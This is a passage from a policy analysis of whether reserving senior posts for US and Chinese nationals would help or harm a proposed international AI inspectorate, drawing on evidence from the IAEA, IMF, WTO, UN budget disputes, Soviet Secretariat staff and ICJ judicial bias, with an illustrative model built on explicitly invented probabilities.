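One Russian in Butler's office was a small concession made during a bitter quarrel, and supporters of reserved posts need not claim that it should have worked. Their better argument is that a great power can manage without most international organisations, but an AI inspectorate without the United States or China would have little left to inspect. Reserving a senior post for each would do much less harm than losing either as a member. The holder of such a post can also warn their government of trouble early and defend the organisation at home. The IAEA probably benefited in this way from Sterling Cole's appointment in 1957, which made it more acceptable to Congress, and from David Waller, who defended it there decades later.

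Acceptance covers four things: joining and staying, paying dues in full and on time, cooperating by giving staff access and the information they need, and abiding by adverse rulings by changing conduct. A post may secure some of these without the others. Membership and payment diverged in 2025, when the United States remained a member of the UN all year but, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026), paid it nothing.

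### Posts as a trade between governments

Kleine (2013), in *Trading Control*, explains reserved posts as an exchange of control. Suppose one government wants an international organisation to be lenient with state-owned companies, and another wants it to be generous on consumer protection. If neither cares much about the other's concern, they can back each other, and both get more of what they want than they would alone.

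The two favours come at different times. Once the second government has its consumer rules, an election may bring in successors who want to break up state-owned companies despite the promise. The first government cannot enforce the deal in court. But if one of its nationals runs the division that deals with those companies, the division can decline to propose anything. Control over the division's proposals therefore protects the first government if the second goes back on the deal. Kleine calls such divisions "national chiefdoms".

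This implies that a division should go to the state with unusually strong views on its subject, and that a state with middling views should not want it much. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), fits this prediction fairly well. Germany and Britain, which paid more into the EU budget than they got back, dominated the budget department. States bordering candidate countries always held the enlargement portfolio. Expertise might also explain this pattern, but governments mostly sent politicians from the ruling party and seldom sent specialists.

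The idea of a mutually useful trade fits the UN less well. Britain and the United States reportedly wanted the same post in 2006, and Russia seems not to mind whether it has Geneva or Vienna. This looks like governments dividing up a limited number of good jobs, with the strongest choosing first. Kleine allows for this, and expects powerful states to choose first and get more divisions than weaker ones. But the more the outcome depends on power, the less that idea explains.

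Kleine set out to explain why governments tolerate one another's influence, and did not test whether a government that holds senior posts stays longer or pays more reliably. The theory suggests that it might, because a government that leaves gives up the influence it gained in the bargain. But the bargain depends on the organisation doing enough different kinds of work that members want control of different parts. Kleine suspects that a body with a narrow remit offers fewer such trades. An AI inspectorate would have a very narrow remit, and Washington and Beijing would both care most about who writes the findings, so neither would accept control of a lesser unit, such as translation, in exchange.

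### Posts as a way round the rules

Randall Stone, another political scientist, argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that a state with attractive alternatives to an organisation cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that hurts it when the stakes are high. If the organisation's rules were inflexible, the powerful state would stay out, and the organisation would lose most of its value to everyone else.

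The solution is an unwritten bargain in which the formal rules apply in ordinary times and give smaller states more say than their power would earn them. In return, the smaller states accept that the leading power will occasionally take control when something urgent is at stake. *Controlling Institutions* argues that formal rules mainly protect weak states and that informal arrangements exist mainly for strong ones.

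Stone predicts that American influence at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, will show up as exceptions to the rules. He expects these exceptions only for borrowers that matter to Washington, and only when they need money urgently. At other times, he expects Washington to leave the staff alone. Stone tests this against IMF records of which loan conditions it imposed, waived or enforced, and follows five crises in detail, from Mexico in 1994 to Argentina in 2001.

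Kleine's chiefdoms, by contrast, give a government daily influence over a division's work. In principle, researchers could distinguish the two accounts by looking at what happens in a quiet year, though Kleine thinks both could be true at once.

Stone gives the better argument for offering great powers something, because it explains why they join at all, but it is also the more worrying argument for an inspectorate. Stone argues that informal access keeps a powerful state in an institution by loosening its duty to follow the rules, and that this works because the state expects to get its way when it matters. In an inspectorate, it matters most when inspectors are about to report a violation by that state. Stone also describes the damage such influence did to the IMF, which tilted so far towards American preferences that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world.

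### The American and Chinese deputies at the IMF

By custom a European heads the IMF and an American is first deputy managing director, the second-ranking official. The United States has only about 17 per cent of the votes, but PONARS Eurasia's *Controlling Institutions*, an account of a talk about Stone's book, reports his conclusion that the United States "runs the show".

It is unclear how much of this is due to the American deputy. Stone points to the IMF's structure. The Executive Board, where the member governments sit, is weak and delegates a great deal to a strong management, which leaves Washington a back channel. An American near the top presumably makes that channel easier to use, but the country that issues the world's main reserve currency would surely get a hearing from a deputy of any nationality.

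The IMF has succeeded in keeping the United States as a member, and the US drove the 2009 decision to triple the fund's resources during the financial crisis. The US record on paying is patchier. In 2010 the members agreed to double their permanent contributions and shift votes towards the large developing countries, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. Having an American as first deputy managing director throughout the delay made no visible difference.

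China got its post more recently, in 2011, when the IMF added a deputy managing director and gave the job to Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank. The post looks more like a reward for China's commitment than a cause of it, because China was already one of the main sources of the IMF's extra funds in 2009, along with the United States, Europe and Japan. Those funds took the form of credit lines, which carry no votes, unlike permanent contributions. The post may therefore have partly compensated China for a voting share it had not yet received.

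Neither case is much evidence of whether great powers abide by adverse decisions. The IMF imposes its conditions on borrowers, and since 2011 neither the United States nor China has been one. Both have therefore had little exposure to such decisions, much like the nuclear-weapon states at the IAEA.

### The deputies at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a harder test, because its members bring cases against one another there and the great powers sometimes lose. Kleine, drawing on two close observers of the WTO, reports an understanding that the United States and the EU would always have one each of its four deputy director-general posts. Yi Xiaozhun, a Chinese national, became a deputy director-general in 2013.

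The WTO's members have made little attempt to trade control of its divisions. They even have a tacit rule, nearly the opposite of a chiefdom, that nobody chairs a committee on a subject in which their country has a strong interest, so an Australian or a Swiss would not chair the one on agriculture. Kleine offers two explanations. One is that the WTO's range of business is narrower than the EU's and its members are more divided. The other is that its secretariat decides so little that there is nothing worth controlling. Either way, a deputy's post there is mostly a mark of rank.

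Holding a senior post did not keep the United States committed to the WTO's system for settling disputes. An American was a deputy director-general throughout the conflict over the Appellate Body, in effect the WTO's court of appeal. Successive American governments complained that the body was exceeding its powers. From 2017 the United States blocked appointments to fill its vacancies, and in December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new appeal.

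A Chinese national held the same kind of post, but in 2020 China joined the EU and others in a substitute arrangement that let them keep hearing appeals among themselves. The two governments therefore took opposite sides on whether to have binding rulings at all, despite holding similar posts. The obvious explanation is that they wanted different things from the court, and the posts had little to do with it.

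Stone's theory explains the American conduct fairly well. Stone notes that in trade the United States has good alternatives to the WTO and can often get more from bilateral bargaining. A deputy director-general has no part in the rulings, so Washington had no quiet way to soften one it disliked. Instead, it disabled the whole court by blocking new judges, whose appointment requires every member's consent.

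Holding a post without influence over the court's rulings gave the United States no reason to accept them. Influence over the rulings might have given it one, but other governments would then have had much less reason to trust the court. Anyone designing an inspectorate faces the same problem.

The deputies' posts also caused a dispute. When Roberto Azevêdo of Brazil left as director-general at the end of August 2020, the members were supposed to choose one of the four deputies as acting head. The United States reportedly insisted on the American deputy, Alan Wolff, and other governments refused. The WTO then had no head until March 2021. The choice would probably have been much less contentious if none of the deputies had come from a great power.

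### American posts and unpaid UN dues

The United States has held more reserved posts at the UN than anywhere else. If holding such posts kept a government paying, the effect should be visible there.

An earlier episode suggests that holding a senior post does not keep a great power committed. An American ran the UN's management department, the post closest to the budget, from 1992 to 2006. Schaefer (2013) observes in *U.S. Must Demand Transparency and Accountability in Appointment of Top-Level U.N. Officials* that American interest in reforming the UN was at its height in this period. Yet the United States fell so far behind on its payments in those years that settling the matter took a special deal in 2000. It paid off arrears because the other members agreed to lower its share of the budget.

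In 2025 the United States stopped paying its UN dues altogether. Americans were then running the department of political affairs, UNICEF and the World Food Programme. UNICEF and the World Food Programme are funded by voluntary contributions, so we can infer little from the unpaid dues about the US government's attitude to them. But the department of political affairs depends heavily on the regular budget, and having an American in charge did not protect that budget.

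Little has changed since, as the debt at two dates in 2026 shows. The February figures come from *US wants curbs on China as a condition for paying UN dues* (Brunnstrom, 2026), and the September figures come from the UN's spokesman, as RIA Novosti quoted him.

| Owed by the United States | Start of February 2026 | Mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | $2.19 billion | $1.31 billion |
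| Peacekeeping, current and closed missions | $2.4 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Tribunals | $44 million | not given |

Between those dates, the United States paid $160 million in February. In September it paid $725 million for the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. The peacekeeping debt still rose by about half a billion dollars, presumably because new bills exceeded the payments.

China is a useful comparison because it has far fewer reserved posts. Eugene Chen, in The Global Observatory's *Reforming the UN Won't Get the US to Pay* (2026), calls it the largest contributor in practice to both the regular and the peacekeeping budgets, and says that it pays late in the year but in full. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026), blames both the United States and China for not paying in full and on time. The two accounts differ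 less than they seem to, since money that arrives late in the year cannot cover salaries due months earlier.

The permanent member with the most posts has the worst payment record, and one with very few posts has a better record. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that holding posts keeps governments paying, though it doesn't show that posts make them less willing to pay.

A state can also pay without supporting the work. In the same summer, according to Human Rights Watch, China tried with Russia's backing to cut many human rights posts from peacekeeping missions, as it had before.

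### What Washington demanded in 2026

In late April 2026 the news agency Devex reported on two American diplomatic notes that listed nine "quick-hit" reforms. Brunnstrom gives five of the demands:

- an overhaul of the UN pension system
- an end to long-distance business-class travel for many staff
- "Further cuts in the U.N.'s senior ranks"
- a 10 per cent reduction in "long-standing, ineffective peacekeeping missions"
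- a block on Chinese payments into a discretionary fund in the secretary-general's office

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Death By A Thousand Cuts* describes this as making the release of more than four billion dollars depend on conditions. That slightly overstates what the United States offered. In the passages that Chen quotes, it "aims to pay a significant portion" of its dues for the 2026 regular budget in return for the reforms, and a further "significant" sum in return for the peacekeeping cuts, so the UN could have met every condition and still been owed a great deal.

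Washington wanted fewer senior posts. None of the five demands was for an American to be given a job or for another country's national to be removed. Americans had long complained about the number of senior posts. In 2013 Schaefer, then at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urged the US mission to press for a reduction, after the number of officials at the top ranks rose from 143 to 193 in under seven years.

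Reserved posts get in the way of the demand for a smaller top tier. When Guterres proposed cuts for the 2026 budget, UN officials said that the top posts were the hardest to abolish, partly because governments prize them and unwritten rules reserve some, according to bbc.bm (2026). The proposal would have removed two under-secretary-general posts, one for policy and one for a special adviser on Cyprus, and six posts at the rank below. Neither of the two is among the well-known reserved posts. If the United States seriously wanted a smaller top tier, it could have started by offering one of its own posts, but it nominated Luke Lindberg for the World Food Programme.

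The demand about China concerns a fund that Chen identifies as the UN Peace and Development Trust Fund, which China finances. The five listed demands target this fund, which involves tens of millions of dollars a year close to the secretary-general, but not the Chinese national who runs economic and social affairs. The notes' drafters evidently thought the money was a more serious source of Chinese influence than the post, or at least an easier one to attack. China's mission replied that attempts to block such cooperation were "doomed to fail". Chen adds that the American arrears make the Secretariat more dependent on trust funds like this one.

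Guterres answered that the dues were a treaty obligation and "non-negotiable". Some of what Washington wanted happened anyway. In July the General Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget 10 per cent below the previous year's, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), though a smaller budget is not quite the same as closing ineffective missions. On 4 August the State Department notified Congress of the $725 million payment, less than 15 per cent of the total debt according to Reuters' *Guterres says he expects UN budget contribution from US very soon* (2026). The money arrived three days before Lindberg's appointment, but the notice was six weeks old by then, so the timing is probably a coincidence.

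The United States may have paid because the cuts persuaded it to. Chen had suggested another motive in May. A member that falls too far behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, so the United States might pay just enough to keep its vote for 2027. To keep its vote for 2028, it would have to pay roughly a full year's dues in 2027, and Chen doubts that it will. The White House's budget request for 2027 contains nothing for the regular budget or for peacekeeping, apart from a possible new fund to spend at its own discretion. Neither explanation involves the Americans in senior posts. A member can lose its formal right to vote by not paying, but the reserved posts seem to have been safe whatever Washington paid.

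The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, described the source of American influence in much the same terms. In *Reforming the UN* (2026), he told a Senate committee that he had not believed his staff when they told him how much leverage the country had in New York. He credited American pressure with a smaller budget and the loss of nearly 3,000 headquarters posts. His prepared statement mentions no American who heads a UN department or agency. By September the State Department said 4,000 positions could be cut, according to IANS's *US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts* (2026).

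Waltz also reported that the United States had pledged and paid $2 billion to funds run by the UN's humanitarian office, after the office agreed to American reforms. Washington was evidently willing to fund this office, which was headed by a Briton, when it liked the terms, even while it was withholding the dues that support a department under an American.

All this fits Stone's picture of a powerful state that can do without an organisation. But Stone also predicted that, in the longer run, a United States in relative decline would have to act with more restraint to preserve the legitimacy of organisations it could no longer dominate. That prediction has fared badly, either because the decline has not gone far enough or because the US government no longer values that legitimacy much.

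### Why the comparison is so difficult

A defender of reserved posts can fairly reply that the United States might have withdrawn further without them, perhaps from the UN altogether. Nobody can observe what it would have done in 2025 with no Americans in senior UN posts. Its choice of which bodies to leave gives the argument some support. It withdrew from the World Health Organization and from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, neither of which had an American head, and stayed in UNICEF and the World Food Programme, which did.

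But Americans run those two bodies largely because the United States has long been a major donor to them and cares about what they do, so its commitment may explain the posts. Novosad and Werker compared posts with dues and found that senior posts generally go to states that already matter, and such states have their own reasons to stay. Simply comparing states with and without posts will therefore tend to overstate how useful the posts are.

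The bias can also run the other way. If an organisation gives posts to reluctant members to keep them from leaving, the members with posts will include the least committed ones, so a post that does help will look useless. France's claim to the peacekeeping post, which apparently began in exchange for lifting a veto, is partly an example of this.

It is safer to follow one state over time. The main American posts at the UN hardly changed between 2007 and 2026, while American payments collapsed after a change of president. So holding posts is not enough to keep a government paying once it has decided to cut. Defenders of the posts should probably claim at most that they might sway a government that is still undecided, as Congress may have been in 1957.

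The other useful cases are China and Britain, which stayed in the IAEA at times when they had no deputy director general there. China wanted to regain that rank but had not made its membership depend on doing so.

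## How an official's nationality can affect a finding

A post that does little to keep a government committed may still be worth having for its effect on findings. Suppose that an agreement limits the size of AI training runs, and that a data centre in one member state has used far more electricity than its operator declared. An inspectorate organised like the IAEA would deal with the discrepancy in four steps, and the deputy who runs the department could influence all of them. Inspectors collect data at the site, analysts interpret the data, the deputy reviews their draft, and the head reports to the governing board.

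### From the electricity meter to the governing board

The deputy has the most freedom at the beginning, before anyone has written anything down. A deputy who wants to protect the operator can send a team to the data centre late or without a chip specialist. The deputy can also warn the government with one phone call, which may do more damage than anything later in the process because the operator can then delete records before the inspectors arrive. Rolf Ekeus kept the destinations of UNSCOM's teams secret for this reason.

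During the analysis, a deputy can narrow the question. The analysts might ask whether cooling could explain the extra electricity, or whether the site could have carried out a larger training run than the agreement allows, and the answer to both may well be yes. If the deputy has them answer only the question about cooling, the draft will be reassuring even though nobody has falsified anything.

At the review stage, a deputy can delay the case or soften the wording. Asking the state for one more explanation is usually reasonable, as is asking again if the explanation is incomplete, but these requests can delay a case by a year. The deputy can also replace "the state exceeded the limit" with "the inspectorate could not confirm the declaration", which may also be true but does not give the board a violation to vote on.

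The head then decides what to send to the board. The IAEA's director general must pass on a report of non-compliance, but this duty has no effect if the draft no longer mentions non-compliance. Once the report reaches the board, the accused government can defend itself through its own diplomats. The deputy can still help them by pointing out where the evidence is weakest.

Soviet officials used several of these methods in ordinary UN business, according to *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report prepared by US intelligence agencies. The report counted 773 Soviet nationals in the UN and its agencies, including 69 at the IAEA. The Soviet mission reviewed the work of each Soviet official in the Secretariat, so it learned of new proposals while their substance was still easy to change.

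In Geneva, a Soviet director of personnel hired nationals of the Soviet Union and its allies on temporary contracts, which did not need approval from New York, so that they could later apply for permanent jobs as insiders. Soviet staff also helped draft the papers on which conferences based their discussions. One paper, for a 1983 conference on trade and development, compared Soviet and Western aid so unfairly that the US government protested. A Soviet under-secretary-general oversaw a press digest for UN staff and delegations, which his assistant edited. The American reviewers found no unfavourable coverage of the Soviet Union in it.

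This account comes from a rival and ends with a call for a long-term Western effort to match the Soviet one. Its examples concern conference papers and press cuttings, which are easier to slant than a measurement that other people can repeat. But it could include only the cases that somebody noticed, so it may have missed others, such as an official quietly leaving a specialist off a team.

### Arkady Shevchenko's two governments

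Arkady Shevchenko, the most senior Soviet official in the Secretariat, later described the system from the inside in his memoir, *Breaking with Moscow*. Kurt Waldheim had accepted him as head of political and Security Council affairs, and he served as an under-secretary-general from 1973 until he defected to the United States in 1978. *Spying at the U.N.* (Sciolino, 1985) reported on the memoir.

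Shevchenko wrote that every Soviet national who took the UN oath had to commit perjury, because Moscow had already made them promise to use the job in the Soviet interest. He often went to the morning briefing at the Soviet mission, where he received explicit instructions. He wrote that his duties included getting Soviet propaganda into Secretariat reports.

Patriotism was only part of the Soviet government's hold on these officials. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Soviet staff handed their whole UN salary to the Soviet mission, which paid them what a diplomat of the same rank earned, plus 10 per cent. The mission also wrote their performance reviews. The nomination for the under-secretary-general's post went to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling body.

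Even so, the Soviet government misjudged Shevchenko, who was also working for the CIA for two and a half years before he defected, according to Time's *Breaking with Moscow*. A former US assistant secretary of state recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *'Breaking With Moscow' Is a Break for U.S. Understanding of the Soviets* that the State Department used to receive reports from an unnamed Soviet source, who turned out to be Shevchenko. The reports described Soviet worries that the US ambassador to the UN was winning over the developing countries. Shevchenko was therefore breaking his oath to the UN on behalf of two rival governments at once, and anyone who judged his loyalty by his nationality would have identified only one of them.

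Shevchenko had reasons to tell a good story, since by 1985 he was living in Washington on lecture fees of $6,000 to $12,000 a speech. The Senate report only weakly corroborates his account, because American intelligence had questioned him at length and the report may well draw on what he said. Secretariat officials and diplomats who had known him provide better support. They told Sciolino that the book contained few surprises, because the first loyalty of Soviet-bloc staff had long been an open secret.

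Brian Urquhart, who had then worked at the UN for 39 years, replied that the international civil service still worked "to a surprisingly large extent". A Western ambassador said that it was wrong to try to get as many posts as possible for one's own nationals, but that everybody did it, and that it was perfectly natural for those people to report back on what was happening at the UN.

### Feltman on how far officials keep the oath

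A more recent account comes from Jeffrey Feltman, an American who held one of the reserved posts as head of the UN's political department from 2012 to 2018. In *Restoring (some) impartiality to UN senior appointments*, he writes that neither the Obama nor the Trump administration ever asked him to do anything that broke his oath. He describes his role as translating Washington's policies for the secretary-general, and wonders whether he would have been more useful to Ban Ki-moon if he had been less careful about impartiality.

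Other officials varied widely in how closely they sided with their own governments. Kieran Prendergast, a Briton who had earlier run the same department, said openly that he thought the invasion of Iraq was wrong, which upset the British government. Wu Hongbo, the Chinese former head of economic and social affairs, told Chinese state television after he left that he had represented Chinese interests inside the Secretariat. As an example, he said he had the head of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile group, expelled from a UN forum on indigenous peoples in 2017. Another under-secretary-general, whom Feltman does not name, always routed his official travel through his home capital and came back enthusiastic about his country's autocratic leader.

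Feltman writes that people inside the UN see French monitoring of the peacekeeping department as closer to the Chinese pattern than to the "benign neglect" that Britain and the United States showed when their nationals ran political affairs. Feltman is American, and colleagues suspected him of taking instructions, so he is not the best witness to American restraint. But Wu's interview does not depend on Feltman's judgement, and what Wu said in it went against his own interest, or at least the UN's.

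If Feltman is broadly right, two posts of equal rank could give two governments very unequal influence. An American deputy whose government rarely calls would not balance a Chinese deputy who expects to return to a ministry in Beijing. The difference could shrink quickly, though, because a future American administration could supervise its nationals more closely.

Feltman attributes much of the problem to officials' careers. Many senior officials are on leave from their own governments and expect to return. He would make them resign from government service before joining the UN, and bar them from certain government jobs for a year after they leave the UN. He would also rotate nationalities in the top posts, starting with the permanent members. The first two measures would weaken a government's influence over an official without excluding any country's nationals, though he admits that the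 one-year bar might be hard to enforce.

### The contest for influence

A government can reward or punish an official whatever the rules say about independence. In *Unilateral Influence on International Bureaucrats* (2012), the political scientist Johannes Urpelainen argues that single governments secretly trying to influence an international organisation's staff is as serious a problem as staff pursuing their own aims, which is the concern of most theories of such organisations. If one government offers an official a future career, another has to offer something better or threaten something worse. Both spend effort on the contest, and a government that expects to lose it may refuse to give the organisation any authority.

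Urpelainen concludes from this model that governments may deliberately keep an organisation weak, even if it then makes bad decisions, because whoever captured a strong one would gain more. Agreements may also favour the states that are worst at influencing officials, to make up for that disadvantage. In the model, the stronger state will accept limits on its influence only if the weaker one can credibly promise to compensate it. This means that the government with fewer friends in an AI inspectorate's secretariat would have good reason to demand either a post there or an inspectorate with little power.

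Kleine (2018), in *Keeping tabs on your cooperating partners*, adds that secrecy makes the contest worse. In 1967 the West German agriculture ministry complained that France, Italy and the Netherlands kept close ties with their citizens in the European Commission. It recommended that Germany do the same, rather than proposing to stop them. Around 1990 other commissioners enlarged their own offices because they thought the Commission's French president, Jacques Delors, was favouring France. The average personal staff grew from 14 in the 1970s to 25 by 1989.

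The Commission's remedy was to let nationals of different states watch one another. By an informal norm, the top civil servant in a department has a different nationality from the commissioner above and the deputies below. Kleine compares this with coalition governments, where one party places a junior minister in a ministry that another party runs. The arrangement can work even if the person watching has no veto, because each government can find out how far the others are going and does not have to assume the worst.

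This is the best argument for paired posts, since an American and a Chinese deputy could each assure their own government that the other was not rigging the evidence. But a commissioner's shadow mostly watches work that concerns other countries. In an inspectorate with two main members, a shadow would regularly read evidence against their own government and would be well placed to warn it.

Michal Parízek's 2017 work treats information as a main reason governments want secretariat posts. According to the summary of it in *Leadership Selection in United Nations Peacekeeping* (Oksamytna, Bove and Lundgren, 2019), officials tell former colleagues in their national governments, who may also be their future employers, how the organisation is working. This prevents staff from building up knowledge that member states lack. During the Cold War, one UN Secretariat unit was staffed entirely by nationals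 of a single superpower and existed only to keep that superpower informed. *Behind closed doors* (2024), which draws on interviews with UN officials, also links governments' informal influence over staffing to their access to sensitive information.

Such leaks do limited harm in most international work, and may even reassure governments that nobody is hiding anything from them. They can do more harm in an inspectorate, which depends on the inspected state not knowing everything the inspectors have learned.

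Officials also bring information about their home countries into the organisation. *Geographic Representation and Information Capacity in International Organizations* (Roberts, 2025) found that the European Commission's economics department made more accurate forecasts for a member state when it employed more of that state's nationals. An AI inspectorate would need people who understand how American and Chinese developers work, and many of them would be American or Chinese. But they could contribute this knowledge as analysts, without deciding what goes to the board.

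### What voting records show about national bias

Researchers can rarely observe how a deputy changes a draft, but they can see how international judges vote. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has 15 judges, each of a different nationality. If a state in a case has no national among them, it may appoint an extra judge for that case, who does not have to be one of its citizens.

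In *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2004) examined the 56 cases in which the judges had voted on substantive questions. Because nobody can say for certain which side should have won, they compared the judges with one another. Unbiased judges may disagree about the law, but a judge from a country in the case should be no more likely than the other judges to support that country.

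| Judge's tie to the state in question | Voted for it when it brought the case | Voted for it when it was defending |
|---|---|---|
| Regular judge of its nationality | 15 of 18 (83%) | 34 of 38 (89%) |
| Extra judge it appointed for the case | 57 of 63 (90%) | 37 of 41 (90%) |
| No such tie | 656 of 1,356 (48%) | 638 of 1,358 (47%) |

The regular judges had nine-year terms and had to keep working with their colleagues, yet they supported their own states almost as often as the extra judges did. Posner and de Figueiredo suggest three reasons: judges identify with their country, governments choose people who already share their views, and a judge who votes against the government may lose its support for reappointment or a later job. They expect the third to matter most in authoritarian states, where a judge who has displeased the government may not be able to find work in the private sector.

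A state is sometimes in the right, so a figure of 90 per cent does not mean that nine votes in ten were biased. Judges with no tie to a party voted against it a little more than half the time, while its own judge did so about a tenth of the time. If the judges without a tie were right on average, a state's own judge voted against it in roughly one in five of the cases it deserved to lose. The United States was a party to 21 proceedings and lost 12, and the American judge voted against it in four. Neither China nor the Soviet Union was a party to any proceeding in the data, so the data provide no direct evidence of how a Chinese judge would treat China.

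Judges may also hide their bias. A defending state usually needs to win on only one issue, such as whether the court may hear the case, so its judge can safely concede the rest. Judges from defending states supported their states in 85 per cent of cases but on only 80 per cent of issues, which fits this tactic. The difference is small and could have other causes. Still, a deputy could do much the same by approving most of a critical draft but removing its most important sentence.

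The authors point out that the two parties' judges cancel each other out, leaving about 13 others to decide. They also studied those others and found strong evidence that judges favour states about as rich as their own and with a similar political system. The evidence on regional and military alliances was weak. The published version, *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005), again reports strong evidence of bias towards the judges' own states and towards states of similar wealth.

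A later study, Ma and Guo's *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, also found strong evidence of bias towards the home or appointing state in cases from 2005 to 2016. *Decision Making on the World Court* (Dyevre, 2025) analysed votes up to January 2023 on which the judges split. The main division was between pro-Western and anti-Western judges, and it largely matched how their home states voted in the UN General Assembly. The analysis leaves out votes on which the judges agreed, but the division still matters for a dispute between Washington and Beijing, because it means that a deputy from a third country may not be neutral either.

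Evidence from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European governments, is more hopeful. Erik Voeten's *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) examined dissents by the court's judges and found no evidence that they systematically favoured states for cultural or geopolitical reasons. It did find some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own government. National bias therefore seems to depend on the court and on how secure its judges' careers are, which supports Feltman's emphasis on what officials do next.

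National bias can also affect how money is distributed. In *Towards the Greater Good?*, Gehring and Schneider (2018) compared EU countries' budget shares when the commissioner for agriculture, who controls the largest fund, was and was not their national. A country's share of the whole EU budget was on average one percentage point higher, or about €850 million a year, when its national held the post. These countries' shares had not been moving differently from other countries' before their nationals took office, so the post probably caused the increase.

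Like a commissioner, a deputy in an inspectorate runs a department and works mostly out of sight. But a commissioner allocates money, and there may be several defensible ways to do that, whereas an inspector answers a factual question that colleagues with the same data can check. This should leave inspectors less room for bias, at least when the evidence is clear.

Judges are closer to inspectors in that both decide whether a state has broken its obligations. However, a judge votes on the record and usually signs an opinion, while a deputy can influence a case without leaving a trace. A judge is also one of 15 or more who decide by majority. If two deputies must both approve a finding, their biases do not cancel out, because either can block it alone.

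### A worked example with invented numbers

The amount of damage depends on the rule for passing on a finding. All the probabilities below are invented and serve only to compare the rules.

Suppose a state has broken the agreement. The finding has to go through the analysts, a neutral deputy and the head, and each passes it on with probability 0.95. If they decide independently, it reaches the board with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.857.

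In the next case, an American and a Chinese deputy replace the neutral deputy, and both must sign. The one from the accused state signs with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.95, so both sign with probability 0.57. After including the analysts' and the head's decisions, the finding reaches the board with probability 0.514. If either deputy may forward the finding alone, it fails at this stage only when both refuse, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.02. The finding then reaches the board with probability 0.884, slightly more often than with a neutral deputy.

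Suppose the neutral deputy forwards a false accusation with probability 0.05, the deputy from the accused state with probability 0.01, and the deputy from the rival state with probability 0.30. The deputy from the accused state then errs least often and the deputy from the rival state most often, which is the reverse of the order for true accusations.

| Rule at the deputies' stage | True finding reaches the board | False accusation gets past the deputies | Share of forwarded cases that are true* |
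|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral deputy | 0.857 | 0.050 | 95% |
| Two deputies, both must sign | 0.514 | 0.003 | 99% |
| Two deputies, either may forward | 0.884 | 0.307 | 76% |

*If true and false cases reach the deputies equally often.

Letting either deputy forward a case alone would ruin the inspectorate's reputation, because about a quarter of the cases forwarded would be false. It would also be hard to get governments to agree to this rule, since each would be giving its rival's national the power to accuse it. Requiring both deputies to sign makes the findings very reliable but blocks nearly half of the true ones.

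Defenders of joint signature can answer that the inspectorate needs both powers, and that each may join only if its own national has to sign. Suppose the inspectorate's value is the chance that both join multiplied by the chance that a true finding reaches the board. Joint signature cuts the chance that a true finding reaches the board by two fifths, from 0.857 to 0.514. To make up for this, the reserved posts must raise the chance that both join by at least two thirds. An increase from 0.45 to 0.75 would be just enough, because 0.45 × 0.857 and 0.75 × 0.514 both come to 0.386. If the chance that both join is already above 0.6 without reserved posts, no increase can be large enough, since a probability cannot exceed one.

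The break-even point depends almost entirely on the deputy from the accused state. The 0.6 is for a fairly honest official. By the rough estimate above, the judges in The Hague opposed their own state in one in five of the cases it deserved to lose. If the deputy behaved like them, the posts would have to make joining five times as likely to break even. With the American judges' record, which is at best one in three, they would have to make it at least three times as likely.

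This calculation leaves out one advantage of joint signature, which is that it stops some false accusations. At the deputies' stage, the rule loses an extra 0.38 of the true findings and stops an extra 0.047 of the false ones. If true and false cases are equally common, the rule is worth having only if a false accusation does at least eight times as much harm as a missed violation. A government that expects its rival to invent charges might well believe it does. The case for the rule would also be stronger if false alarms were much more common than violations, as they could be in the early years, when nobody yet knows what normal data from an AI data centre look like.

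The example also assumes that the deputies affect a case only when it reaches them. If a deputy warned the operator, and the operator deleted records, the analysts might pass on a true finding with probability 0.70 instead of 0.95. Only 0.65 of true findings would then reach the board if either deputy could forward a case, compared with 0.857 with a neutral deputy and no leak. A deputy who saw the inspection plan could cause most of that loss even without the power to block a case.

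## Ways to place United States and Chinese nationals in an AI inspectorate

How much harm a deputy from an accused state could do depends on what the inspectorate lets its American and Chinese officials see and decide. The two governments have not yet begun to debate this. By December 2026 they had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, neither of which requires a shared staff.

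### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The talks between the United States and China on AI guardrails began in September 2026, around Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported a first round while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and the Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the term AI, which the Chinese statement uses. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*).

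In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is the closest the two countries have come to inspection, but each government would still test its own companies' models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. They still agreed on some basic limits, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), although Washington had tightened its export controls on AI chips just before the meeting. AsiaOne's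 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans to take part in all military decisions that use AI.

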